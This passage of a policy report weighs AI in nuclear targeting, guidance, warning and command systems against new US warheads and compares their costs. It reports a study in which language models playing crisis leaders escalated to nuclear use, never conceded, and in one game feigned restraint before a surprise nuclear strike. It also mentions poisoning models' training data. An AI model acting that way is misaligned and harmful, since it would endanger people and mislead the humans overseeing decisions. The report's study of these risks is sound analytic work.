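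They have a stronger case that the fuzes did not give planners a whole new list of targets. The Navy's larger W88 warhead could already destroy hardened targets, and it had used a similar fuze from the start. The arsenal as a whole could therefore attack much the same targets as before, but with many more of its warheads, so each side can be right about what it measures.

The dispute spread to Britain, which uses the same fuze. Its defence ministry said that the warhead's destructive power had not changed, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Small Fuze* argued that the upgrade would let British Trident submarines threaten hardened targets for the first time. At least one Russian institution also noticed the claims about the fuzes. The Russian International Affairs Council's *U.S. Nuclear Warheads' Scary Modernization* summarised the tripling estimate and asked what Russia should do,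 although Cooper and Lamborn thought nobody would ever know whether rivals had noticed.

Several former officials thought the fuzes could take the place of other weapons. Andrew Weber, who chaired the council that approved their development, told the Center for Public Integrity that they reduced the need for new air- and sea-launched cruise missiles. Michael Elliott, who had worked on nuclear plans at Strategic Command, said more effective warheads could mean fewer warheads, depending on the strategic situation. Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House adviser, said greater accuracy had helped persuade military leaders that the country could cut its deployed force by up to a third, as President Obama announced in 2013. But Obama wanted Russia to make cuts too, and the reduction never happened. The United States also went ahead with the cruise missiles and their warheads, the W80-4 and W80-5.

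The same question arises for the W93, whose low weight is meant to let submarines attack from further away. Officials told the Center for Public Integrity that the refitted W76-1 and W88 already let submarines patrol a wider area of ocean and fire along more varied paths. If so, the refits already provide part of the W93's intended benefit, and Congress could ask how much more the W93 would add.

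Kristensen and colleagues quote a description of the W88's 1980s fuze as "an early and sophisticated use of artificial intelligence in a weapon". The fuze used radar to correct for errors in the warhead's path, which most engineers today would call automatic control. It is a precedent for upgrading a weapon with sensors and computing, but it is little evidence of how well machine learning would do the job.

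### Planning and retargeting

Adaptive targeting means changing the list of targets, and their order of priority, as new intelligence arrives. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes how AI could help. Software would combine satellite images and other reports with a database of known sites, and rank the targets by the threat they pose, their importance and their current position. It might then suggest changing which weapon is assigned to which target. Targeting officers would review the changes before anyone acted on them. After an attack, the software would compare new images with old ones to judge whether the target still worked.

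Feedback of this kind could reduce the number of warheads a plan requires. Suppose a plan covers 100 targets and each weapon has a 75 per cent chance of destroying its target. A planner who sends two weapons to every target uses 200 and destroys about 94 targets. If the planner could send one to each, see which 25 survived and send a second only to those, the same result would take 125 weapons. But the satellites and radio links would have to keep working during a nuclear war. A missile that survived the first attack could also be launched before the second, so the saving is most plausible for targets that cannot be used to retaliate.

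Militaries already use AI to help choose targets in conventional war, and Saltini and colleagues cite Ukraine and Israel as examples. They infer AI's role in American nuclear targeting from official hints. The head of Strategic Command called AI "central" to modernising nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), but he was referring to data processing, information-sharing and decision support, and said human judgement would remain final. Saltini and colleagues expect targeting to be a secondary use, after warning and decision support.

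Better planning could weaken the case for putting more warheads on each missile, since that case depends on how many targets planners must cover. It would not help with a mission that no existing warhead can perform.

### Guidance

A ballistic missile measures its motion with gyroscopes and accelerometers, and combines the readings with a stored model of the Earth's gravity. Its rockets stop after a few minutes, and the warhead then falls without power or steering for the rest of the flight. Bunn and Tsipis list the main sources of error as imperfect instruments and, on the way down, winds, air density and uneven burning of the nose cone. Errors in the gravity model and in the target's recorded position also reduce accuracy.

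Machine learning could help reduce some of these errors before launch. A model trained on test data might predict how a gyroscope drifts as it ages, so that the missile could correct for it, and better weather forecasts could reduce errors on re-entry. After release, an ordinary warhead can't steer, so software can only improve the timing of its explosion, as the W76-1 fuze does. Steering a weapon all the way down requires new hardware, such as the B61-12's guided tail, even if the nuclear parts stay the same.

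Test data are also scarce and unrepresentative. The United States tests its land-based missiles by firing them from California to the Marshall Islands. No country has test-fired a land-based missile over the North Pole, the route such missiles would probably take in a war. A correction that a model learned from test flights might be wrong on that route because gravity and weather differ there.

The automatic fuzes and the guided bomb are in service. Public descriptions of them mention radar, sensors and computing but not machine learning, whose use in nuclear guidance is better treated as a research possibility. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* (2026), a post by a blogger writing as pimpale, predicts more boldly that AI-assisted research will make missiles accurate enough for very small warheads, cutting civilian deaths in an attack on nuclear forces from millions to tens of thousands.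 Greater accuracy could in principle allow much lower yields under the lethality formula, but the attacker would still have to know where the targets were and get the warheads to them.

### Finding mobile launchers and submarines

Russia, China and North Korea put some missiles on trucks, partly because silos became easier to hit. A truck can move after a satellite has seen it. If it drives at 40 kilometres an hour in an unknown direction, after 15 minutes it could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of where it was seen, an area of about 314 square kilometres. After half an hour the radius is 20 kilometres and the area about 1,260 square kilometres. The area grows with the square of the time, though roads and terrain limit where a heavy launcher can go.

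Reducing a missile's error from 100 metres to 50 makes almost no difference if the attacker knows the launcher's position only to within five kilometres.

AI can shorten part of the delay between taking an image of a mobile launcher and striking it. Suppose analysts take ten minutes to recognise the launcher in the image and the weapon takes 20 minutes to arrive. If software cuts the analysis to one minute, the total falls from 30 minutes to 21 and the search area falls by about half. The launcher can still move during the flight, and the weapon can only adjust if it receives a new position on the way. Continuous tracking helps more than occasional images, but the sensors have to keep the launcher in view.

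An opponent may not detect a submarine for weeks. Even at ten kilometres an hour, a submarine could be anywhere in about 180,000 square kilometres of open sea a day after its last detection. AI might pick out a faint sound or disturbance that a human would miss, but only if a sensor was close enough to record it. Saltini and colleagues describe a US Navy concept for a network of undersea sensors and unmanned vehicles, which could supply such data if the Navy built it on a large scale.

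Some AI for searching images has been in use for years. *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?*, which Loss wrote at Livermore in 2019, describes Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017 to analyse drone video in the campaign against Islamic State. It also cites a 2018 Reuters report on a secret Pentagon programme that used AI to look for hidden nuclear missiles. How well such systems find real launchers is not public.

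Loss summarises a 2017 study by Lieber and Press, who calculated that 20 radar satellites could observe at least 90 per cent of North Korea's roads on as many as 50 passes a day. Adding eight drones would keep about 97 per cent of the roads under constant watch. Even 50 satellite passes a day would leave an average gap of almost half an hour, so constant watch depends on the drones, some of which would have to fly inside North Korean airspace. Loss mainly objects that the calculation assumes somebody recognises every launcher that a sensor records.

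### How the other side can hide

In 1991 coalition aircraft flew about 1,500 strikes against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers in 43 days. Aircrews reported destroying about 80, but the official survey of the war could not confirm any of them. They seem to have hit mostly decoys, or tanker trucks and other vehicles that looked like launchers to the sensors. Sensors have improved greatly since then, and Loss notes that other scholars consider the comparison outdated. But the episode shows how a cheap decoy can mislead an attacker even when the sensor reads it accurately.

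If 20 launchers each have four decoys that the software can't distinguish from real launchers, the attacker has 100 targets instead of 20. Better image recognition may expose crude decoys, but the defender can then build ones that also imitate a launcher's heat or radar reflection. Tunnels and covered shelters hide the launchers, so the software has nothing to analyse. The defender can also corrupt the software's training data. For example, it might park modified trucks where satellites will photograph them in peacetime, so that analysts label them as launchers and the model learns to look for the wrong features.

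Loss adds several problems with machine learning itself. There are few genuine pictures of launchers and many of other vehicles. If one image in 1,000 shows a launcher, a model that never reports any is right 99.9 per cent of the time but finds no launchers. Engineers can create artificial images to even out the numbers, but the model may then mistake ordinary trucks for launchers. Nobody can test the complete system realistically, because the only full test would be an attack on a nuclear-armed state.

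Some of these objections are now weaker. Loss wrote in 2019, when most image-recognition systems did one narrow task and transferred badly to others. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) describes how general-purpose models have since taken over many tasks that once needed specialised systems. A model that can combine images with intelligence reports and knowledge of how missile units operate may need fewer pictures of launchers. The lack of a realistic test and an opponent's changing methods are harder to overcome. AI can also help the opponent design decoys and check which of them fool a detector.

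A disarming attack also has to succeed against nearly every weapon. If an attacker had an independent 95 per cent chance of finding and destroying each of 20 launchers, it would have only a 36 per cent chance of destroying them all. At 99 per cent each, the chance would be 82 per cent. Loss therefore doubts that AI could give leaders enough confidence to attack in peacetime. But he thinks it might seem "good enough" to leaders who believed that an enemy attack was about to begin, which would increase their incentive to strike first.

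### Forecasts of exposed forces

In more recent forecasts, AI changes the sensors and weapons as well as the analysis. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) predicts that by the mid-2030s AI-assisted research could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. A country with a lead in AI could then build what it needed for a disarming strike faster than a rival could build countermeasures.

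pimpale's more detailed scenario is set between 2032 and 2038. It assumes that either the United States or China has a significant lead in AI, and that it can afford large satellite networks and roughly 100,000 missile interceptors in space. The interceptors are essential to the scheme because they would deal with the missiles that the attack missed, so the attacker would no longer have to find every launcher. pimpale estimates that the leading country would need two to five years to get there once its lead was large enough.

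The scenario's timetable for AI already looks slow. It expects models to complete multi-day tasks independently in the early 2030s, but today's models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Even so, factories would still have to make the satellites and interceptors, and rockets would have to launch them. pimpale acknowledges that experiments would eventually limit the pace of research however capable the AI became. A rival could also watch much of the construction.

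Loss and the forecasters disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Loss asks whether better image analysis can find mobile missiles with roughly the sensors of 2019, while the forecasters imagine a far larger surveillance and defence system. In pimpale's preferred case, the attacker hardly needs AI to find launchers because it strikes without warning while the launchers are parked at their bases. A defender could counter this by keeping some launchers on the move, and pimpale concedes that tunnels and decoys are fairly quick to build. The forecasts are therefore most persuasive when the defender is slow to respond.

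The evidence about submarines is more limited. Pruet and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, imagine that AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at today's pace, before the last of the twelve planned Columbia submarines was first deployed. They offer this as an illustration and avoid predicting dates. Even that much progress would not necessarily make the ocean transparent, since that depends on what signals a submarine gives off and how many sensors a navy can deploy. Still, the scenario gives planners a reason not to rely on submarines alone for the next 50 years.

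### What better targeting cannot cover

Very deeply buried sites are the clearest case where better accuracy can't replace yield. The lethality formula assumes that a more accurate weapon can get closer to its target, but a warhead that explodes on the surface directly above a command post is still several hundred metres away if the post lies under that much rock. More yield helps, and so does exploding underground, which transfers more of the energy into the rock. Kristensen and colleagues expect the US military to keep its most powerful warheads for the deepest command posts. The new fuzes could help indirectly by letting the W76-1 take over other targets, which would free the larger W88 for these posts.

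Some buried sites are shallower. Paul Hommert, who directed Sandia while its engineers developed the new fuzes, told the Center for Public Integrity that the fuzes would improve the chances of destroying many buried command posts. The arms control scholar James Acton called the gain relatively modest and thought the added risk of escalation outweighed it. AI might also help find entrances, air shafts or power lines, so that an attacker could cut off a site without crushing it. An opponent can respond by adding entrances, building false ones or digging deeper tunnels.

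Targets spread over a wide area are another exception. Once a weapon can land near the middle of a large airfield, more accuracy adds little, and the area destroyed depends mostly on yield and the number of weapons. The B61-13 is partly meant for such targets, though a government could decide that an existing high-yield weapon was enough, or that it did not need to destroy the whole site.

If the air-delivered NDS-A turns out to be a bunker-buster, it would be among the hardest of the weapons now under discussion to replace with better targeting. But like the earth penetrator that Congress rejected in 2005, it might need only a stronger casing and a new delivery method, not a new nuclear design.

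## AI in warning, command and communications

Accurate missiles are of little use for retaliation if the order to launch them never arrives, and a false alarm could lead a President to launch them by mistake. NC3 has to prevent both failures. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes this as an "always/never" requirement: crews must always be able to carry out a President's order, and must never launch a weapon without one. These aims conflict because each extra check makes a mistaken launch less likely but a valid order more likely to arrive late or not at all.

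The United States handles nuclear warning, command and communications with about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to one estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) traces the use of computers in this work to the 1950s, when the SAGE network began processing radar data to guide air defences. Engineers are therefore adding AI to a system that was already partly automatic.

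### From sensor to order

Infrared satellites can detect the heat of a missile's engines within minutes of launch. Ground radars pick up the missile later and track it through space. Software has long filtered both signals, and by the 1970s it could tell a missile's plume from background heat. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* reports that early-warning sensors already use simple forms of AI. According to Hays, the Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that pick out missiles in cluttered surroundings, and engineers are exploring AI that could recognise when space debris or reflected sunlight has caused an alarm.

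A warning system then combines the readings and checks whether two sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, agree. This practice is called dual phenomenology. AI could speed up this comparison (sensor fusion) and flag readings that fit no known pattern (anomaly detection). Austin Long, a nuclear policy researcher at MIT, suggests in an essay in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) that AI could also bring in intelligence about an opponent's readiness and patrols.

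If the threat looks serious, officers bring senior commanders and the President into a series of secure conferences. They may have only 15 to 30 minutes' warning of an intercontinental missile, and only a few minutes' warning of one fired from a submarine. The President has a binder of reference material, the Black Book, to help with a quick decision. Long describes how this binder could gradually become an AI adviser. Staff could put the same pages on a tablet, then add links to databases, then use software to predict what the President is looking for, and finally have it recommend options with their pros and cons. He thinks each step could be reasonable but is probably riskier than the one before. Planners could also use AI to draft new options during a crisis.

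If the President orders an attack, a command centre sends the crews a short coded message over several radio and satellite links at once. Submerged submarines receive it by very low frequency radio, partly from aircraft that trail long antennas. AI could find a working route when an enemy has jammed or destroyed some of the links. Two people must then check the order independently, and most weapons have electronic locks that prevent arming without authorisation. AI might help detect irregularities in these checks, but Hays points out that engineers built the locks partly to slow the process.

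In the background, staff defend the networks against hackers, maintain antennas and update cryptographic keys. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is developing autonomous software agents for network defence. The table summarises the public information. Hays wrote that, as of January, the United States had not explicitly decided to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3.

| Task | Public status of AI | What an unnoticed error could do |
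|---|---|---|
| Filtering sensor signals | Simple forms in use | Create or hide a warning |
| Combining sensors, flagging anomalies | Under study | Give every commander the same wrong picture |
| Cyber defence | In development | Cut a working link or let in an intruder |
| Maintenance of NC3 equipment | Proposed | Leave a fault unrepaired |
| Drafting and comparing options | Proposed; Strategic Command is exploring decision support | Hide a good option or favour a bad one |
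| Repairing networks, routing messages | Proposed | Delay an order or leave out a decision-maker |
| Checking codes before arming | Proposed | Block a valid order or accept a false one |
| Deciding to launch | The United States and China reject it | Start a nuclear war |

### Informing a decision and shaping it

Software that drafts options or routes messages can shape a decision, whereas software that filters signals or finds a failing antenna informs the people who decide. A President is unlikely to choose an option that the software has left out, and an adviser cannot object if the network fails to connect them. Hays rates maintenance and training as low risk and such routing errors as medium risk. His high-risk category covers any launch without human approval and any opaque threat assessment that drives a decision to launch on warning.

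Warning is hard to classify because it only provides information, but in a country prepared to launch before enemy missiles land, it is also the first step towards a launch. Long considers the risk of an AI false alarm "likely modest" compared with that of the existing semi-automated system. The roundtable for which he wrote his essay was less confident, and its report warns that using AI to combine warning data may make accidental error more likely. Neither Long nor the report gives error rates. Long is right to compare AI with the existing system rather than a perfect one, but the result of that comparison depends on whether AI adds a check or replaces one.

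The Soviet Union went much further towards an automatic launch. Once leaders switched on its Perimetr system, it would enable a launch under certain conditions without further action from them. Long attributes this to a leadership that had no clear succession and did not trust its officers with the decision, and he thinks a similar regime might be tempted to use AI. AI may also be tempting because it could make nuclear threats more effective, as Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*. Their earlier experiments suggested that automated threats may be more credible because people have less control over them.

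### How often an alarm would be real

False alarms are an even bigger problem in warning than in missile maintenance, because real attacks are much rarer than failing parts. Suppose software makes 10,000 automated checks a day and wrongly reports an attack once in every million checks. (All the figures in this example are invented.) In a year it makes 3.65 million checks and raises about 3.7 false alarms. Suppose also that the chance of a real attack in any year is one in 1,000, and that the software would always detect it. The chance that an alarm is real is then:

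0.001 / (0.001 + 3.65) ≈ 0.03%

Now add an independent second source that always confirms a real attack but wrongly confirms one false alarm in 1,000. Confirmed false alarms fall to about 0.0037 a year, or one every 270 years:

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.0037) ≈ 21%

The second source makes an alarm far more informative, but a confirmed alarm is still more likely to be false than real.

This result depends on the sources being independent, meaning that an error in one does not make an error in the other more likely. Infrared and radar sensors are nearly independent, because sunlight that triggers a false alarm on an infrared satellite does not produce a radar echo. But if engineers use the same model to interpret both, or train two models on the same data, a single flaw can produce both the false alarm and its confirmation. The table shows how quickly such shared errors eliminate the benefit.

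| Evidence | False alarms a year | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| One source | 3.7 | 0.03% |
| Two sources; 10% of false alarms come from a flaw they share | 0.37 | 0.3% |
| Two sources; 1% come from a shared flaw | 0.04 | 2.4% |
| Two independent sources | 0.0037 | 21% |
| Three independent sources | 0.0000037 | 99.6% |

In 1979, a training tape fed a simulated Soviet attack into the computers of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command. Other command centres relied on those computers, so the false alarm reached them too. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which had detected nothing. Hays notes that the alarm led to a threat assessment conference but not to the next stage, a missile attack conference. If one AI system had both read the sensors and produced the display, the officers might have had no separate source to check.

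An alarm is also more likely to be real in a crisis. If the chance of an attack in the coming week were one in 100, a single alarm that week would have about a 12 per cent chance of being real, and a confirmed one more than 99 per cent. This is a good reason to give warning officers intelligence about an opponent's readiness. But if the intelligence exaggerates the danger, they will put too much trust in a false alarm. And if the software has already used that intelligence to decide whether to raise the alarm, officers who consider it again will count the same evidence twice.

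If a warning system waits for two independent sources to agree, and each detects 99 per cent of real attacks, the system will detect only about 98 per cent. A government that wants fewer false alarms must accept a slightly higher risk of missing an attack, or pay for better sensors.

### Training without real attacks

No country has ever launched a large nuclear missile attack, so there are no recordings of one to train an AI model on. Warning systems have observed many test flights and other launches, which show how a single missile appears in sensor data. For an attack by hundreds of missiles, with decoys, jamming and nuclear explosions that disrupt the radars, engineers have to use synthetic data (simulated sensor readings). If they train and test a model on the same simulation, it may score perfectly and still fail against a tactic that nobody simulated.

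Engineers can measure false alarms much more easily than missed attacks. As a rule of thumb, if software makes no errors in *n* trials, they can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below 3/*n*. At 10,000 checks a day, 300 days without a false alarm would show that the false-alarm rate was below one in a million. To show with the same confidence that the software misses fewer than one attack in 100, they would need it to detect about 300 real attacks without missing any. The false-alarm data also come mostly from peacetime. In a crisis an opponent may move its missiles, test more of them or interfere with the sensors, and the software may then make new errors.

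An opponent can also cause errors on purpose by corrupting training data, which can mislead targeting software too. The Federation of American Scientists memo also lists inputs designed to deceive a model already in use. Such attacks may go unnoticed in a large model because engineers can't easily see how it reaches its results.

### Why a human in the loop may not be enough

The United States has promised to keep a "human in the loop" for any decision to use nuclear weapons. This bars software from ordering an attack, but it doesn't guarantee that the person forms an independent judgement. People tend to trust a computer's output more than they should, which is known as automation bias. According to the Federation of American Scientists memo, this bias can move a person from "in the loop", making the decision, to "on the loop", merely observing it.

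Greater reliability can make this worse. In the example above, two independent sources would wrongly agree only once in 270 years, so an officer could serve a whole career without seeing a confirmed false alarm or learning to overrule one. With a single source and 3.7 false alarms a year, officers would get plenty of practice but might start to dismiss every alarm.

Another problem, Hays writes, is that nominal human oversight often collapses when people are rushed or overloaded. He compares this to the 1988 case of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because the ship's computer had correctly recorded the airliner as climbing while crew members reported that it was descending towards them. This suggests that people under pressure can misread accurate information from a machine, in addition to trusting its errors.

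In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams questions what human control means if leaders rely on AI assessments, or if events move so fast that they need AI to keep up. A person adds an independent check only if they can see evidence the software has not already interpreted and have enough time to examine it. Hays also wants the software to show leaders the trade-offs between several courses of action, including diplomatic ones, instead of giving them a yes-or-no choice.

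### Language models in simulated crises

Nobody can check advice about an opponent's intentions against radar data. Yet some of the decision aids that Hays describes would give such advice, by simulating how an adversary might react to each American move. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London tested how three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, behave when they play the leaders in a crisis. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

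The models led two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn they assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident, which made the action one to three steps more severe than the model had chosen. The opponent saw only the result and did not know it was an accident.

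At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent of games reached the level of strategic nuclear threats. The table shows how often each model crossed three thresholds.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic attack or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
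| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column is misleading on its own. Models reached all-out war three times, but only Gemini chose it. In both of GPT-5.2's cases, the model chose a lesser, though still extreme, action, and the accident rule escalated it to all-out war. No model chose one of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

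GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Against the other models, it won none of four open-ended games and six of eight with deadlines. In one game with a deadline, it showed restraint for 18 turns, and Gemini predicted a conventional attack on the next. GPT-5.2 instead chose a wide nuclear campaign, which an accident turned into all-out war. A tool that infers a real opponent's intentions from past behaviour could fail in the same way.

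The scoring rules make the rates of nuclear use hard to interpret. On each turn, the side that took the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a large enough lead won the game. Escalating was therefore partly good play. No people played the same game for comparison, although Payne cites an earlier study in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts. He accepts that 21 games are too few for firm statistics. The deadlines were also tied to particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate the effects of the two. Newer models have since replaced the ones he tested.

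Simulated games are better for exposing weaknesses than for estimating probabilities. A few games can show that a model that seems cautious in one setting may be aggressive in another. Engineers who test a decision aid without a deadline therefore can't assume it will behave the same way with 15 minutes left. The games can't show how a President would respond to the tool's advice. Payne says no one proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions.

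### More time and stronger networks

AI could still make a mistaken launch less likely by reducing the time analysts need to confirm a warning. If software cut this from five minutes to two, leaders would have three more minutes to think. Hays argues that clearer warning data could allow longer conferences with more participants. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, also sees room for AI to improve how warning systems process, verify and present information.

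Faster analysis gives leaders more time to decide only if nobody else uses up the minutes it saves, for example if officers don't respond by asking the President for a faster decision. At the Federation of American Scientists roundtable, one panellist argued that delay can itself calm a crisis, because slow human channels leave room for diplomacy. The Pentagon's general AI strategy, by contrast, treats the adoption of AI as a race.

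Stronger communications are a safer way to gain time. A government that expects to be able to give orders after an attack has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. AI could help by rerouting messages around damaged links and by finding software flaws before an attacker does. Neither task requires judging what an opponent intends, which makes these tools easier to test. They still need limits, because software that can reroute orders can also misdirect them, and every new connection gives hackers another target. AI can't replace a destroyed transmitter, so the network also needs spare aircraft, satellites and cables.

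### Reviews, risk frameworks and voting

A fail-safe review independently examines how an accident, a mistake or an unauthorised person could cause a nuclear weapon to be used. Congress required one in its defence act for fiscal 2022, covering nuclear weapons, NC3 and the warning system. Isabelle Williams wants all nuclear-armed states to carry out new reviews that take AI into account. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative article, earlier reviewers could assume that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately, but these assumptions may no longer hold. A review could at least establish where AI is already in use.

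Software can change several times between reviews, so each new tool also needs its own tests. The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes a common risk framework. Testers would measure how often a model invents information, whether operators rely on it too much and how well it withstands attack. The tests would include operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, because automation bias matters most in those conditions. The federation's roundtable report adds that a support tool should need new tests and new permission before it takes on a more sensitive task. Otherwise, a program approved for sorting messages might end up deciding which ones the President sees.

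To manage the risks of AI, the memo also proposes giving DARPA and the Pentagon's AI office a place on the Nuclear Weapons Council, where the Pentagon and the Department of Energy approve military requirements and trade-offs for nuclear weapons. The council would also be a sensible forum for considering whether an AI upgrade makes a planned warhead less necessary, because both departments take part.

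Another possible safeguard is to have several different models vote. Suppose three models each give a false alarm once in 10,000 readings, and the system raises an alarm only if at least two of them do. If their errors are independent, the system gives a false alarm about once in 33 million readings. If one error in 100 has a cause that all three share, it gives one about once in a million readings, more than 30 times as often.

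Models from different companies may share such causes, because they learn from similar data by similar methods. The three models in Payne's games had distinct styles of play, but none made a concession, so a vote among them would never have recommended one. Voting would probably work better among systems that use different sensors and kinds of software, including simple rules that engineers can inspect.

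### Whether better NC3 can replace a new warhead

Better nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) mostly serves a different need from new warheads, so AI in warning and communications usually complements them, and the United States is paying for both.

AI that makes communications more reliable could reduce the number of warheads that planners want. Suppose that a plan needs 800 warheads whose crews receive the order. If each crew has an 80 per cent chance of receiving it, the country needs 1,000 warheads; if better communications raise the chance to 95 per cent, it needs about 842. The real saving is harder to estimate because a single failure can cut off a whole submarine, and putting more warheads on that submarine would not help. Long suggests that software could also reassign weapons during an attack and so allow a smaller force, but he places software that redesigns an attack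 by itself among the riskiest uses of AI.

The W87-1 is the most likely candidate for an indirect substitution. One reason to keep land-based missiles is that submarines are hard to communicate with in wartime. If the United States could show that its orders would reach submarines even after an attack, it would have less reason to put several warheads on each Sentinel missile, and so less need for large numbers of W87-1s. Much of the improvement in communications would have to come from hardware, such as the E-130J aircraft that the Navy is developing to relay orders to submarines. AI could help keep the links working, but the government would still have to decide to rely more on submarines and buy fewer warheads for land-based missiles.

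## Comparing the costs

AI tools cost far less than a new warhead, but buying them saves money only if the government cancels, shrinks or postpones something else. A fair comparison requires knowing how much the United States spends on its nuclear forces, how much of that spending depends on the new warheads, and when it has to pay.

### What the $946 billion covers

The broadest official estimate comes from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which works out the cost of policies for Congress. CBO (2025) expected nuclear forces to cost $946 billion from 2025 to 2034, or about $95 billion a year, without adjusting for inflation.

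| Part of the estimate, 2025–2034 | Billion dollars |
|---|---|
| Operating and sustaining forces | 357 |
| Modernising delivery systems and the weapons they carry | 309 |
| Modernising the weapons laboratories and factories | 72 |
| Modernising NC3 | 79 |
| Allowance for likely cost growth | 129 |
| Total | 946 |

People often quote $154 billion for NC3 instead of $79 billion. Both figures come from CBO, but the larger one also includes $75 billion for running the existing warning, command and communications systems. The table already counts that $75 billion under operation, so adding the $154 billion to the other lines would count it twice.

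Warheads account for little of the total. Of the $309 billion for delivery systems and weapons, $272 billion goes to the Pentagon for missiles, submarines and bombers. The other $37 billion, less than 5 per cent of planned spending before the allowance for cost growth, pays for all the warhead programmes and a new submarine reactor. A government that wanted large savings would have to seek them in delivery systems and factories as well as warheads.

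CBO's previous estimate, for 2023 to 2032, was $756 billion. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists called the 25 per cent rise a "train wreck" after years in which officials had played down the costs, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Will Cost Nearly $1 Trillion Over Next Decade* (2025). He has a point, but about a third of the increase comes from moving the estimate's period two years later, which replaces two cheaper years with two in which several programmes will be in full production.

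CBO updates the estimate every two years, so the next should appear in 2027. It will probably be higher, because the current one uses plans from March 2024 and budgets have since grown faster than CBO projected. *Costs Soar in $1.45 Trillion Defense Request* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants $71.4 billion for nuclear forces in fiscal 2027. With NNSA's $27.4 billion for weapons, the total is almost $99 billion, whereas CBO expected annual budgets to peak at $91 billion in 2031. The two counts differ somewhat, because CBO includes only part of the cost of bombers, which also have conventional missions.

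### NNSA's request and the share for AI

NNSA's $27.4 billion request for fiscal 2027 is 35 per cent more than its regular appropriations for fiscal 2026. But NNSA also received $3.9 billion from a 2025 law, most of it for use in fiscal 2026. If all of that counts towards 2026, the increase is about 13 per cent.

The request includes $4.9 billion for making pits, $910 million for simulation and computing, and $499 million for the office that develops new weapons quickly. NNSA identifies only $162 million as AI spending, or about 0.6 per cent of the total, compared with $118 million in 2025 and $220 million in 2026. The money supports a second year of pilot projects and the hardware to run them. Some of the projects are to enter early production use.

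Williams puts the cost of NNSA's AI work in 2026 at $600 million, more than twice the $283 million that the budget identifies for AI across the whole agency. He may have included supercomputers that run both AI and ordinary simulations, or the $115 million for AI in the 2025 law. The Department of Energy has also asked for $1.2 billion for a new AI and quantum office, which will help pay for the Genesis Mission and its computers. If the weapons laboratories use those computers, some of the cost of their AI will appear in another budget.

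AI spending is harder to identify in the Pentagon's nuclear programmes. Liang reports large sums for AI in the defence request but does not say how much would go to missiles, warning or communications. Legislators can therefore estimate the cost of AI for warheads but not of the other upgrades.

### Estimates for the main programmes

The five current warhead programmes cost between about $100 million and $28 billion each, according to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026), which takes the range from NNSA's fiscal 2025 stockpile plan. The low figure is probably for the B61-13, whose budgets from 2025 to 2028 total about $115 million. NNSA estimated the W87-1 at $15.9 billion in fiscal 2023, and Liang sees signs in the latest budget that the agency has since revised that figure. The W93 is therefore the programme most likely to be at the top of the range.

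These figures omit some of the cost of putting the warheads on missiles. The Navy has asked for $841 million in fiscal 2027 for the Mark 7, the shell that will protect the W93 as it re-enters the atmosphere. NNSA has asked for $1.1 billion for the warhead itself, which brings the total request for the year to about $1.9 billion.

Sentinel is much more expensive. In July 2024 the Pentagon estimated its cost at $141 billion in 2020 prices, 81 per cent more than the 2020 estimate of $78 billion. CBO attributes most of the recent growth to the silos, the launch centres and the changeover from Minuteman III, and very little to the missile. CBO's ten-year projection leaves out at least $34 billion of the increase because nobody yet knew when the Pentagon would have to pay it.

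Even the $141 billion estimate is out of date. The Pentagon promised a new one for the summer of 2026 but had not finished it by September. Scanlon (2026) reports in *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks* that the work involves replacing more than 600 facilities in five states. In October, Hadley (2026) reported in *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* that the Air Force may also have to buy land for 120 of the new silos.

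The main building of the Savannah River pit plant has a budget of $23.5 billion. NNSA plans to spend about $11.3 billion on the plant between fiscal 2027 and 2031. These costs may rise, as they did at another large NNSA plant, the Uranium Processing Facility in Tennessee. In December 2024 NNSA raised its cost estimate for that facility to $10.35 billion and delayed completion to January 2032. It blamed the pandemic, suppliers, labour shortages and its own "overly optimistic assumptions". By April 2026 the project was 79 per cent complete, and Williams expected full operations ahead of the revised schedule.

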